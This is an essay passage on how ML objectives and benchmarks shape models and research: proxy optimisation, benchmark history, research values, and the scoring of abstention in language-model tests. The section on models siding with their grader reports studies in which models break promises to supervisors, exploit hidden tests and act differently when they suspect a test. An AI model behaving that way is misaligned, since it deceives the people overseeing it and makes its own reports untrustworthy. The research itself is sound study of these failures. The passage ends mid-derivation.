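In some cases the most accurate model is the wrong one. D'Amour and colleagues cite a classifier for skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around lesions they suspect are cancerous. The ink reflects a doctor's judgement, so the most accurate model for those photographs has to use it, and removing the ink lowers the test score. In the pronoun task, by contrast, a developer could choose the version with the weakest stereotypes and lose at most half a percentage point of accuracy.

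### Interpretability as a tie-breaker

The statistician Leo Breiman drew attention to such ties in 2001 and named them after *Rashomon*, a film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same crime. Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici later defined a problem's Rashomon set as all the models in a chosen class whose loss is within a small margin of the best.

Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that these sets often contain models a person can read. Her best-known example is a rule that predicts whether somebody will be arrested again within two years. It predicts another arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Florida, the rule is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts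 have used.

If the two really tie, accuracy is no reason to choose or reject the short rule. One argument for it is that a defendant can check whether the court has counted the prior offences correctly.

Choosing models by accuracy alone can leave developers with opaque models most of the time, even though the criterion doesn't penalise interpretability. Suppose a team tries 50 opaque models and one simple one, all equally good, and keeps whichever scores highest on the test set. If luck alone separates the scores, the simple model has a 1 in 51 chance of being chosen. The team will probably end up with an opaque model, even if nobody dislikes simple ones, unless someone deliberately selects for interpretability.

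Researchers disagree about how often a simple model is as accurate as a complex one. Rudin's argument is most convincing for tables of noisy records, where even the best model makes many mistakes and there are often many different models with nearly the same accuracy (a large Rashomon set). No short list of rules classifies X-rays as accurately as a neural network does. If the opaque model is two percentage points more accurate, somebody has to decide whether being able to follow a model's reasoning is worth losing two points of accuracy.

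### Criteria that compete for a limited resource

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models competing criteria. The state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes that a person cares about, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$. The person's utility $U(s)$ and a cost $C(s)$ both rise with each attribute, and only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible. Each attribute $s_i$ has a minimum value $b_i$. The person gives a machine a proxy utility that depends on only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps changing the world to increase the proxy.

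Their example is a system that recommends posts on a social network. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, because user attention and screen space are limited. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the designers put only those two in the proxy.

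Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts at (3, 3, 5, 5). The squares add up to 68, so there is some room to spare. If the machine uses that up first and treats the two scored attributes equally, it passes through these states:

| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
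| 6 | 6 | 3.74 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy at first raises true utility from 16 to 20, the highest the constraint allows. After that, each further gain in revenue and engagement requires a proportionally larger loss of diversity and well-being. The last step raises the proxy by 0.14 and lowers true utility by 1.86. The designers see only the proxy, which rises throughout.

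Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem covers any continuous proxy that omits at least one attribute and increases with each attribute it includes. If the machine fully optimises the proxy and the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the machine could reduce it slightly to increase an included attribute, which would raise the proxy further.

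Optimising some criteria and ignoring others need not be harmful. If the minimum for diversity and well-being were 4 instead of 0, fully optimising revenue and engagement would raise each of those two to 5.83, and true utility would end at 19.7, well above its starting value.

The second theorem says when the harm has no limit. Pick any level of utility $u$, however low. Under a certain condition, if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough, full optimisation must end with utility at or below $u$, whichever attributes the proxy includes. The condition is that for every $u$ the set

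$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u\}$$

is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The theorem also runs the other way, so without this condition the guarantee fails.

An example with two attributes shows the effect. Utility is their sum, and the proxy counts only the first. Raising an attribute to a positive level $s$ takes $s + s^2$ units of resources, lowering one below zero frees one unit for each unit it falls, and 12 units are available. The best state is (2, 2), with a utility of 4. If the second attribute cannot fall below 0, the machine ends at (3, 0), with a utility of 3. With a floor of −30 it ends at (6, −30), with a utility of −24, and with a floor of −98 it ends at (10, −98), with a utility of −88. If each attribute instead took one unit of resources per unit at every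 level, the machine could trade one for the other forever without changing utility. That case fails the condition, because the set of states with acceptable utility is unbounded.

The theorems assume that every attribute draws on the same limited budget, so once the budget is spent, one attribute can increase only if another decreases. Whether this is true of a real recommendation system is an empirical question that can't be answered by mathematics alone.

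### Paying for one task out of two

Economists had already studied the same problem in people. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A teacher, for example, might be willing to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and have no preference about how to divide the time between teaching arithmetic, which the school tests, and encouraging curiosity, which it can't measure. Any bonus for test results, however small, would then lead the teacher to spend all 40 hours on arithmetic. Holmström and Milgrom showed that if the work is worthless without some attention to the unmeasured task, the employer can do best by paying a fixed wage, even when it measures the other task perfectly.

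The result depends on the tasks being substitutes, so that time spent on one makes the other harder for the worker. If they are complements, a bonus for one raises effort on both. Machine learning has no real equivalent of the fixed wage, under which a teacher still teaches without a bonus, because a model has nothing to learn from without a loss. The closest a developer can come is to train less hard on the proxy.

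### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

The objective in these models omits something, but an objective can also do damage by including something that matters only as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a three-state example that works like this. A musician dislikes rehearsing, which is worth −1 a day, and loves performing, which is worth 100. Each concert needs one day of rehearsal, and the musician waits an average of 100 days for the next booking. A machine that plans the musician's days should always follow a rehearsal with the concert, which gives $(100 - 1)/102$, or about 0.97 a day.

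Suppose the reward function gives rehearsing 5 instead of −1, because rehearsals lead to concerts. Going on to the concert then earns $(100 + 5)/102$, or about 1.03 a day, while rehearsing forever earns 5 a day. Because of this small error in the reward, the machine never lets the musician perform, and the musician gets −1 a day, the worst outcome available.

Learning the reward from human choices can introduce this error. People pick the rehearsal because of where it leads, but the usual method, which RLHF uses, treats the choice as a preference for rehearsal itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps by where they lead, the method learns how promising each state is instead of how good it is. Their theorem about severe harm covers only the three-state example, but they expect similar problems wherever the best states are hard to revisit and a promising but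 unpleasant state is easy to stay in.

### When crowding out does not occur

Crowding out, in which unscored criteria are neglected or made worse, happens only when several conditions hold at once. One is that no spare resources remain. The recommendation system began with spare resources, and while they lasted, pursuing two criteria did not harm the other two.

The criteria must also conflict for optimising one to worsen another, and some don't. Lowering log loss improves calibration, and under a proper scoring rule it also removes contradictions between related answers. A developer who wants both risks little by optimising hard, provided the loss is a proper scoring rule.

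Stopping early also helps. In the recommendation example, the proxy can rise from 6 to 14, which is 98% of its possible improvement, before users are worse off than at the start. Almost all the net harm comes from the last 2%. But the best point to stop is at a proxy of 10, about halfway, and the designers can't identify that point from the proxy alone. They would have to measure diversity and well-being, at least occasionally, which they had left out because they were hard to measure.

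Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider revising the objective as the world changes. At each review, the designers should score the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those that add the most utility per unit of resources. When the constraint is on the sum of squares, these are the attributes at the lowest level. The designers were therefore right to score revenue and engagement at (3, 3, 5, 5), but should have switched to diversity and well-being by (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74). As long as the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often the designers review the objective, each round makes people better off, until the sensitivities are too close for the designers to tell which attributes to favour.

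The proviso about waste matters because a machine could raise the proxy by destroying a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue. The only safe choice with the worst such machine is to switch it off at once. Revising the objective also requires that the machine leave people free to change it.

Designers could also make the machine leave every omitted attribute unchanged. In the example, it would then stop at (5, 5, 5, 5), the best state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this would be hard in practice, because designers would have to protect many things they had not thought to list.

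### Models that side with their grader

Developers now train language models with reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, where an automatic grader scores the result. A model might learn to do what the user wants or to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the user wants, both kinds of model behave identically and get the same score. When the grader makes a mistake, the model that follows the grader scores higher, so training favours it.

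In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a way to test whether a model follows its grader's preferences or those of OpenAI's leadership. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are swapped. The difference between the copies' code shows which authority the model follows. The swap is essential because in earlier trials that described only one authority's preference, models often generalised it to everybody.

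They applied the test to four checkpoints, versions saved at successive stages, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The tendency to side with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law grew during training, on average across 14 sets of programming tasks. The increase was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. Results for conflicts that did not involve the grader changed little, which suggests that the later checkpoints had not simply become better at absorbing documents.

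Code style is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tried honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to finish the job. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
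| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both columns, the documents describe OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The late checkpoint was far more dishonest than the early one when dishonesty seemed likely to score well, and more honest when honesty did. More training had made the model's honesty depend much more on what the grader seemed to reward, so developers can't rely on that honesty once nobody is grading.

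Training that rewards cheating appears to strengthen a model's tendency to shift towards its grader's preference. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that outside researchers had trained to cheat on programming tests. On one style of code, the average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

A failed replication is also evidence that the effect is not inevitable. For a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this type of training, and did not find the effect. This single null result could mean that the documents did not change what the model had learned about its grader, a problem Højmark and colleagues also had on some tasks. It could equally mean that the effect depends on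 the model, or on how long and how intensively its developers train it.

### Why such traits spread

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues offer a framework for measuring these pressures by splitting the change in how common a trait is during reinforcement learning into the separate pressures that cause it. One prediction is that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL*, which studies a simplified mathematical model, reaches the similar hypothesis that enough variety in the tasks can make reasoning about reward dominant by the end of training, even if it is very rare at the start.

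Some rough arithmetic shows why variety in training tasks might matter. Suppose training lasts 2,000 steps, and each step multiplies the weight of any trait that helps on that step's task by 1.01. Suppose also that a habit of working out what the grader checks starts with a millionth of the weight of a trick that works on only one task. If there is only one task, both grow equally and the habit still has a millionth of the trick's weight at the end. If the steps are split evenly among ten tasks, each trick grows for only 200 steps while the habit grows for all 2,000, so the habit ends with about 60 times the weight of any one trick.

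But doing what the user intends is also a general strategy, and it would grow just as fast in this calculation. Variety explains why general strategies beat narrow ones, but not by itself why seeking reward would beat honest work. That happens only if graders reward something other than what users want. Better graders should therefore weaken the pressure to seek reward, though nobody can check every task perfectly.

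Cheating also occurs outside such experiments. Højmark and colleagues report that when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model built exploits into its intermediate submissions to get information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

The strength of these tendencies seems to vary a good deal between models. The other models had lower detected rates, Kimi K2.5 moved only slightly towards its grader even after training that rewarded cheating, and Olmo 3 showed no effect. However, Højmark and colleagues found that some models recognise a conflict between user and grader as a test, and side with the user because they expect the test to reward it. A model with a low rate may therefore behave worse when it sees no sign of a test.

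## Why accuracy became the main standard, and whether it is neutral

Grading shapes what researchers do, much as it shapes what models do. In machine learning, funders and conferences now grade researchers mostly on predictive accuracy. But for about thirty years after a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College founded the field of AI, researchers had no agreed way to tell whether a program was any good.

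### From rival schools to shared tasks

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, use 45 interviews, archives and a dataset of 90,000 papers to reconstruct what changed. They describe early AI as split into schools that disagreed about what intelligence is. John McCarthy thought that reasoning followed rules of logic, Marvin Minsky thought that it arose from many simple modules working together, and Frank Rosenblatt built networks inspired by the brain. Most of these researchers tested their ideas on toy problems such as puzzles and virtual blocks, and success there was poor evidence that a program could handle anything harder.

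Their main funder was DARPA, the American military's research agency, which backed people instead of projects and attached few conditions. It gave MIT \$2.2 million in 1963. Its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the results. According to a history DARPA commissioned, they relied partly on the "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" at researchers' presentations.

This trust did not last. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared the appeal of speech recognition to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and most funding for the subject ended. In the 1980s, companies invested heavily in expert systems, which apply hand-written rules, but these disappointed too. One medical system diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because nobody had written a rule to exclude it.

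In 1985 a DARPA manager, Allen Sears, proposed funding speech recognition through a competition. Teams would work on the same task, and the organisers would score each program by the share of words it transcribed correctly in recordings the teams had never seen. The winner would get the grant, but every team had to share its methods. The arrangement became known as the common task framework or, more casually, benchmarking.

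Charles Wayne, another DARPA manager, ran the first contest in 1987. A rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University competed against a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that picks the most probable words for a series of sounds. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly. A year later, with five more teams invited, it beat the rule-based system decisively.

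The score was crude because it counted every wrong word equally. A program that transcribed a doctor's "fifty" as "fifteen" lost no more than one that wrote "a" instead of "the". But within two years the score had shown which approach transcribed speech better, a question that decades of argument had not settled. It did not explain how people understand speech, which many of the linguists had wanted to know.

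### The case for benchmarks

A benchmark lets people compare methods without trusting whoever invented them. If the test data are hidden and a computer does the scoring, a funder can see whether a method works without understanding it, and an unknown student can beat a famous laboratory. One of the speech researchers complained that being tested this way was like being back in first grade, but money was scarce and most of them took part.

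*Data Science at the Singularity* (Donoho, 2023) credits the speed of recent progress in AI to three practices: sharing data, sharing code that others can rerun, and holding challenges with a fixed metric and a public leaderboard. Each depends on the others. Netflix ran a \$1 million contest in which teams did not have to share their code, so rivals could not easily build on one another's work. In much clinical research the data are private, so outsiders cannot rerun the analysis. When researchers share data and code without a challenge, they have no agreed measure of improvement. With all three practices, a researcher can reproduce a new result within minutes and start trying to beat it.

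Donoho even thinks that deep learning, the use of large neural networks with many layers, was replaceable, and that other methods would also have improved greatly with the same money and attention. Nobody can check this directly, but challenges had already driven large improvements in recognising faces, fingerprints and voices before deep learning took over. Donoho admits that the approach is narrow. Random tweaks that happen to suit the test can also win a close contest, so other researchers still have to examine how the winner works.

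Statistical theory gives a more basic reason for caution. A test score is a fair estimate of future performance only if nobody has used the test to choose the model. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and a team submits 1,000 sets of random answers. The team flips every answer in the sets that score below 50%, then takes the majority answer to each question across all 1,000 sets. The combined answers will score about 60%, although the team has learned nothing that would help it answer new questions.

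In theory, researchers should keep test sets locked away. Instead, they put them on the internet and used them repeatedly, as Moritz Hardt describes in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. According to textbook theory, this much reuse should have made the results meaningless.

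Researchers have found that models rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10 as on the far larger ImageNet, and that ImageNet rankings carry over to many other datasets. For the most demanding test, researchers built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images meant to resemble ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. Accuracy figures do not carry over, even between similar datasets, so Hardt regards the rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks.

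This is good evidence that accuracy on a shared test can identify better methods when the methods differ substantially. Accuracy is less helpful for choosing between models that score almost the same, such as the copies of one image classifier that D'Amour and colleagues compared. A stable ranking by accuracy also does not show which model is fairer or easier to understand.

Hardt is less confident about benchmarks for language models. Developers train these models on much of the internet, so one model may have seen more material like the test than another. A remedy is to train every model on the same task-specific data just before testing. A harder problem is that language models do many tasks, and someone has to combine the results. Suppose a leaderboard orders four models by their average rank on three tasks:

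| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |

B is in first place. If we remove C and D, A's ranks become 1, 1 and 2, for an average of 1.33, while B's average stays at 1.67, so A takes the lead. The order of the two strong models therefore depends on whether the two weak ones are included. Averaging the raw scores would avoid this, but the result would then depend on the scale of each task's scores.

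The labels on such leaderboards can also overstate what the benchmarks measure. According to *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026), many prominent benchmarks are presented as tests of knowledge or reasoning in general but mostly test science and engineering, especially mathematics. It concludes that these benchmarks serve marketing more than measurement.

### How benchmarks and deep learning reinforced each other

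For the first 25 years of benchmarking, researchers valued more than accuracy. Koch and Peterson point out that papers often included learning curves, which show how accuracy rises with the number of training examples, so methods that needed less data got credit for it. Under the theories of the time, simplicity and speed also counted in a method's favor. Several kinds of model were about equally accurate, so researchers could choose one because they could interpret it or prove things about it.

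In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest with an error rate more than ten percentage points lower than any rival's. Its design closely resembled LeNet, a network from 1989, but it had 60 million parameters instead of about 10,000. Its makers could train it because they used graphics chips and had over a million labelled images. Other kinds of model gained much less from extra data and computing power.

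Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking and deep learning then strengthened each other. A revised version of the paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, calls this relationship a "symbiosis". Large networks achieved the accuracy that benchmarks rewarded. They were also so opaque that reviewers found it hard to judge them by theory or explanation, which made benchmark scores even more important. For a researcher who needed to publish, the safest approach was to make a slight improvement to the current best network.

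Some researchers objected at the time. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht compared deep learning to alchemy in a 2017 award speech because nobody understood why it worked. Yann LeCun, one of its pioneers, replied that sticking to methods with a good theory was like looking for lost keys under the street light when you had dropped them elsewhere.

Koch and Peterson measured the shift by counting papers on five approaches at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018. From 2013, papers on deep learning multiplied while output on the others stayed roughly flat, so the others' share of a fast-growing field shrank. They call the result a monoculture, after the farming of a single crop.

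The counts show that the field narrowed, but not how much benchmarking contributed. Researchers would also have moved to deep learning if it was simply the best tool. Benchmarks had coexisted with a variety of methods for decades, so they cannot have narrowed the field on their own. Koch and Peterson themselves give a large role to graphics chips, big datasets and technology companies' spending. Their interviews offer some evidence that benchmarks mattered too. A scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computation guarantees at least a small improvement in the score, while an intellectual breakthrough is unpredictable.

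Choosing methods by their current scores can also lead researchers to abandon ideas too early. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, describe how many researchers left neural networks around 2000 for support vector machines, which did better on benchmarks at the time. The neglected work included the LSTM, a network for sequences from 1997 that later powered voice assistants. Neural networks survived because a few people kept working on them. A benchmark result brought most of the field back in 2012, so this history also counts in favour of benchmarks.

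People who create popular benchmarks have a lot of influence over what others work on. A researcher who tracked the use of datasets from some 400 institutions told AIhub that about 12 of them had created the datasets behind half or more of all use. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that most people who draw conclusions from a benchmark had no part in making it. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes benchmarking as a source of exploitation and marginalisation within AI research. Hardt accepts much of the ethical criticism, including the charge that building large datasets exploits poorly paid workers, but still thinks benchmarks drove the field's progress.

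### What researchers say they value

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, looked for the field's values in its most successful papers. They took 100 highly cited papers from the conferences NeurIPS and ICML, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. They then read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each and marked every sentence that presented some property as desirable. These are the six most common values:

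| Value | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalisation | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |

No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Sixty-eight percent did not mention any need in society that the work might serve, and 98% did not mention possible harms.

Several of the other values depended on performance. Papers treated a model as general if it scored well on several datasets, and valued efficiency mostly because it allowed larger models, seldom because it saved resources. They also used words such as "progress" and "improvement" to mean higher accuracy. They consistently measured performance as an average that counts every example equally. Birhane and colleagues regard this choice as a value judgement, but the papers did not discuss it.

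Marking values this way takes judgement, and pairs of annotators agreed only moderately on which values a given paper contained, though they agreed well on which values were most common overall. The sample consists of highly cited papers, which are not typical, and the newest are from 2019. Conference papers are also short and have to persuade reviewers, so researchers who did not mention harm were not necessarily indifferent to it, though the omission suggests they did not expect reviewers to ask about it.

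A much larger survey, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025), searched 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022 for words that signal ten values. Computer vision papers stressed performance, generalisability and novelty. Papers on operating systems and computer architecture stressed efficiency and performance, so AI is not the only field that emphasises performance. Interdisciplinary fields, such as computational biology, mentioned openness more often. In AI-related fields, seven of the ten values became more common over the decade.

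Jiang and colleagues suggest that AI researchers have learned to spell out their values in abstracts, which would explain that increase more simply than a growing concern for values other than accuracy. Their word lists also have a known weakness. When Birhane and colleagues tried automatic methods on the papers in their own study, the methods missed values that authors expressed more subtly and overcounted the obvious ones. A word list can easily find "outperforms", but it may miss concern for the people a system affects, because authors can express that concern in many ways.

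### Criteria that lack a ready-made answer

Benchmarks worked partly because the early tasks had clear right answers. A photograph either contains a bird or does not, and the rules of Go determine who has won. Lotfi and colleagues argue that safety, interpretability and alignment with human values are different because people first have to work out together what counts as success. Researchers disagree about what makes a model interpretable, and there are several conflicting accounts of alignment. A benchmark for such a goal may speed up progress towards whichever definition became popular first.

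They add that researchers have had decades to check that better scores on capability benchmarks go with more useful systems, but have no comparable record for safety benchmarks. They accept that tests such as how often a model refuses harmful requests are real progress, but worry that the field will settle on them before anyone knows whether they track what matters.

The two kinds of goal are less distinct than this suggests. Capability benchmarks also rest on human decisions. CheXNet's test, for example, had no independent ground truth. And some safety questions have factual answers, such as whether a model broke a promise to its supervisor in a test, or whether it is well calibrated. The argument is strongest for words like "aligned" and "interpretable", because two people can agree on everything a model did and still disagree about whether the word applies.

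Lotfi and colleagues also respond to the objection that nobody can observe the discoveries that benchmarks prevented. They concede this and compare the situation to conservation, where biologists protect many species without knowing which will prove important. That is a reason to fund some research that cannot show a better score, but it gives funders no way to decide how much.

### Is accuracy a neutral standard?

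The history explains why accuracy became the main standard, but one could still think it is the only standard free of moral and political judgement. Philosophers of science have long debated a similar claim, the value-free ideal. Under this ideal, moral and political values may influence which questions scientists study, but only epistemic values, those that help in getting at the truth, should influence their conclusions.

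The argument from inductive risk is an objection to this ideal. Richard Rudner gave a classic version in 1953, and Heather Douglas revived it in 2000. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts a hypothesis has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson applies this to a program that detects people in images. Users can tolerate more errors if the program switches on an office light than if it stops a self-driving car.

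A short calculation shows where the value judgement enters. Suppose a false alarm costs 1 and missing a person costs $L$. If the probability that someone is there is $p$, reacting has an expected cost of $1-p$, and not reacting has an expected cost of $pL$. The program should react whenever

$$p > \frac{1}{1+L}$$

For the light, the two mistakes may be equally bad, which gives a threshold of 0.5. For the car, if missing a person is 999 times as bad as braking for nothing, the threshold is 0.001. Data about images cannot determine $L$. Plain accuracy sets $L$ to 1, which is as much a judgement about harm as any other value.

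The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities and let others decide what to do, without accepting or rejecting anything themselves. This reply suits machine learning well, because a model trained with a proper scoring rule outputs probabilities, and the owner of the light and the maker of the car can each choose a threshold. Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability still has to accept that the probability is correct. This matters for imperfect models, because log loss and the Brier score penalise the same error in a probability differently, and a developer has to choose between them. Inductive risk therefore applies fully to systems that output decisions, but much less to those that output good probabilities.

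Johnson also makes a more radical argument, which Sterkenburg sets out step by step in *Values in Machine Learning*. It starts from the fact that data alone never determine what to predict about new cases. Suppose a model must label two new X-rays as healthy or diseased. There are four possible pairs of true labels, and whatever the model predicts, it gets both right for one pair, one right for two pairs and none right for the last. Every method therefore gets one of the two labels right on average across the four pairs. This is a small example of the "no free lunch" theorem. A method can do better only if it assumes something about how new cases resemble old ones.

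Engineers therefore need standards for choosing assumptions, and the usual candidates are Kuhn's criteria, such as accuracy, simplicity and consistency. Johnson denies that anyone can cleanly separate these criteria from social and political values, and gives two reasons, both building on work by the philosopher Helen Longino.

Kuhn's list of criteria for choosing theories favours those consistent with accepted ones, while some feminist philosophers favour novel theories, because accepted ones have often ignored women. Preferring novelty for this reason is openly political. But preferring consistency also has political effects in a field whose accepted theories ignore women, because it helps to keep women ignored.

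The other reason is that a criterion can have social assumptions built into it. Johnson's example is a sleeping drug that regulators approved after trials that did not account for differences in how men and women metabolise it. Many women then took too high a dose. Treating the male body as the standard case looks like a preference for simplicity, but it also reflects men's privileged position.

Sterkenburg thinks this argument is hasty, and borrows distinctions from the philosopher Zina Ward. If "value-laden" only means that values helped cause a choice, then every algorithm is value-laden, because somebody had to decide that the problem was worth solving. Asking what reasons there are for a choice is more informative. A politician who owns a nursing home may vote for better elderly care to make money, which is a motivating reason, while the needs of the elderly are a justifying reason for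 the same vote. Similarly, a company may want a better model to sell, but the justification for training it with log loss can be that this loss rewards honest probabilities.

Reasons of that second kind can be purely epistemic. For example, the dominance argument for coherent probabilities rests only on closeness to the truth. Sterkenburg finds such reasons throughout the theory and practice of machine learning, but does not conclude that algorithms are value-free, because putting epistemic aims into practice always requires other judgements. For instance, a team has to decide how much money to spend on reducing the error further, and learning theory does not determine how much accuracy is worth.

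This seems the better account of how values enter. Johnson is right that justifying the use of accuracy for a given purpose requires saying something about that purpose. But this does not make every reason for preferring one algorithm to another partly political. If two models estimate the same quantity for the same people, and one is closer to the truth for every person, its advantage does not depend on anyone's politics.

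The sleeping drug fits this account too. The standard dose was wrong for many women, and a test that included enough women would have revealed this failure of accuracy. Suppose one dosing rule is right for 95% of men and 60% of women, and another is right for 85% of both. The first rule is more accurate in a trial where 90% of the patients are men (91.5% to 85%), but the second is more accurate if half the patients are women (85% to 77.5%). Both comparisons are correct, and whoever designs the trial has to decide which patients it should represent.

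## Guessing and abstention in language models

Test designers also have to decide how to score "I don't know." Most tests of language models give it zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model can't lose points by guessing. Kalai and colleagues use theorems to explain why pretraining produces falsehoods, and they argue that this kind of grading is a main reason the falsehoods persist through later training.

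### When a guess pays

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right about the year a bridge opened. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing has an expected score of 0.3 and abstaining has a score of 0. Guessing would have the higher expected score even with a 1% chance of being right. If each wrong answer instead loses a point, guessing has an expected score of $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$, so the model does better by abstaining.

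In general, if the answer has probability $p$ of being right and an error costs $L$ points, guessing beats abstaining when

$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

| Penalty $L$ | Threshold $t$ | Expected score of a 30% guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 0.07 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.40 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.00 |

On a question with four options, a penalty of 1/3 of a point for a wrong answer cancels the advantage of guessing at random. Examiners have long used such penalties in tests for people. Until 2016, the SAT, an American college entrance test, deducted a quarter of a point for each wrong answer on questions with five options.

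A designer who dislikes negative marks can get the same effect by giving credit for abstaining. A right answer then earns 1, an abstention $t$ and a wrong answer 0. Subtracting $t$ from all three scores and dividing by $1-t$ gives 1, 0 and $-t/(1-t)$, which is $-L$. The two schemes therefore reward the same behaviour, though the spread of scores differs.

Adding one test with a penalty to a collection without penalties changes little. If a model behaves the same way on ten equally weighted tests and only one deducts a point for each error, the average penalty is 0.1 and the confidence threshold for answering rises from zero to 9%. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues want to change the grading of the main benchmarks and don't expect another specialised hallucination test to be enough.

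### What popular benchmarks reward

In the 2025 version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its grading instructions suggest that a reply admitting ignorance could still score lower than a passable one with factual errors.

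They illustrate the effect with the results of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows of the table apply the scoring rules above to the published percentages.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined | 1% | 52% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | −51 | −4 |

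The older o4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of just 0.05 points per error would reverse the ranking.

The two models differ in much more than how often they guess, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of grading. It shows that an accuracy leaderboard would rank the model most people would trust less above the other. It is harder to establish from outside how far developers have trained their models to suit such leaderboards, because human raters who like confident replies could also push a model toward guessing. But the incentive to guess under accuracy grading follows from arithmetic, unlike most claims that a score has displaced something valuable.

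### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each benchmark question. If the penalty for wrong answers were hidden, a model would have to guess how cautious to be, and benchmark designers would have to agree on a single penalty. With a stated rule, designers can test the same model at several confidence thresholds. A model that is 60% sure of an answer should give it when the threshold is 50% and decline when it is 75%. A model that habitually answers does well only under small penalties and one that habitually declines does well only under large penalties, while a model that follows the rule can do well under both.

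The 2026 version of the paper, in *Nature*, reports a test of this on four frontier models. Each question was followed by an instruction to abstain if the model's probability of being correct was below a stated threshold, and a note that abstaining would earn credit equal to that threshold. All four models abstained more often as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, however, all four scored lower than a program that always abstains.

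To see how badly the models must have judged their own answers, let $c$ be the share of questions a model answers and $a$ its accuracy on those. Its average score is $ca + (1-c)t$, and a program that always abstains gets $t$. The difference is

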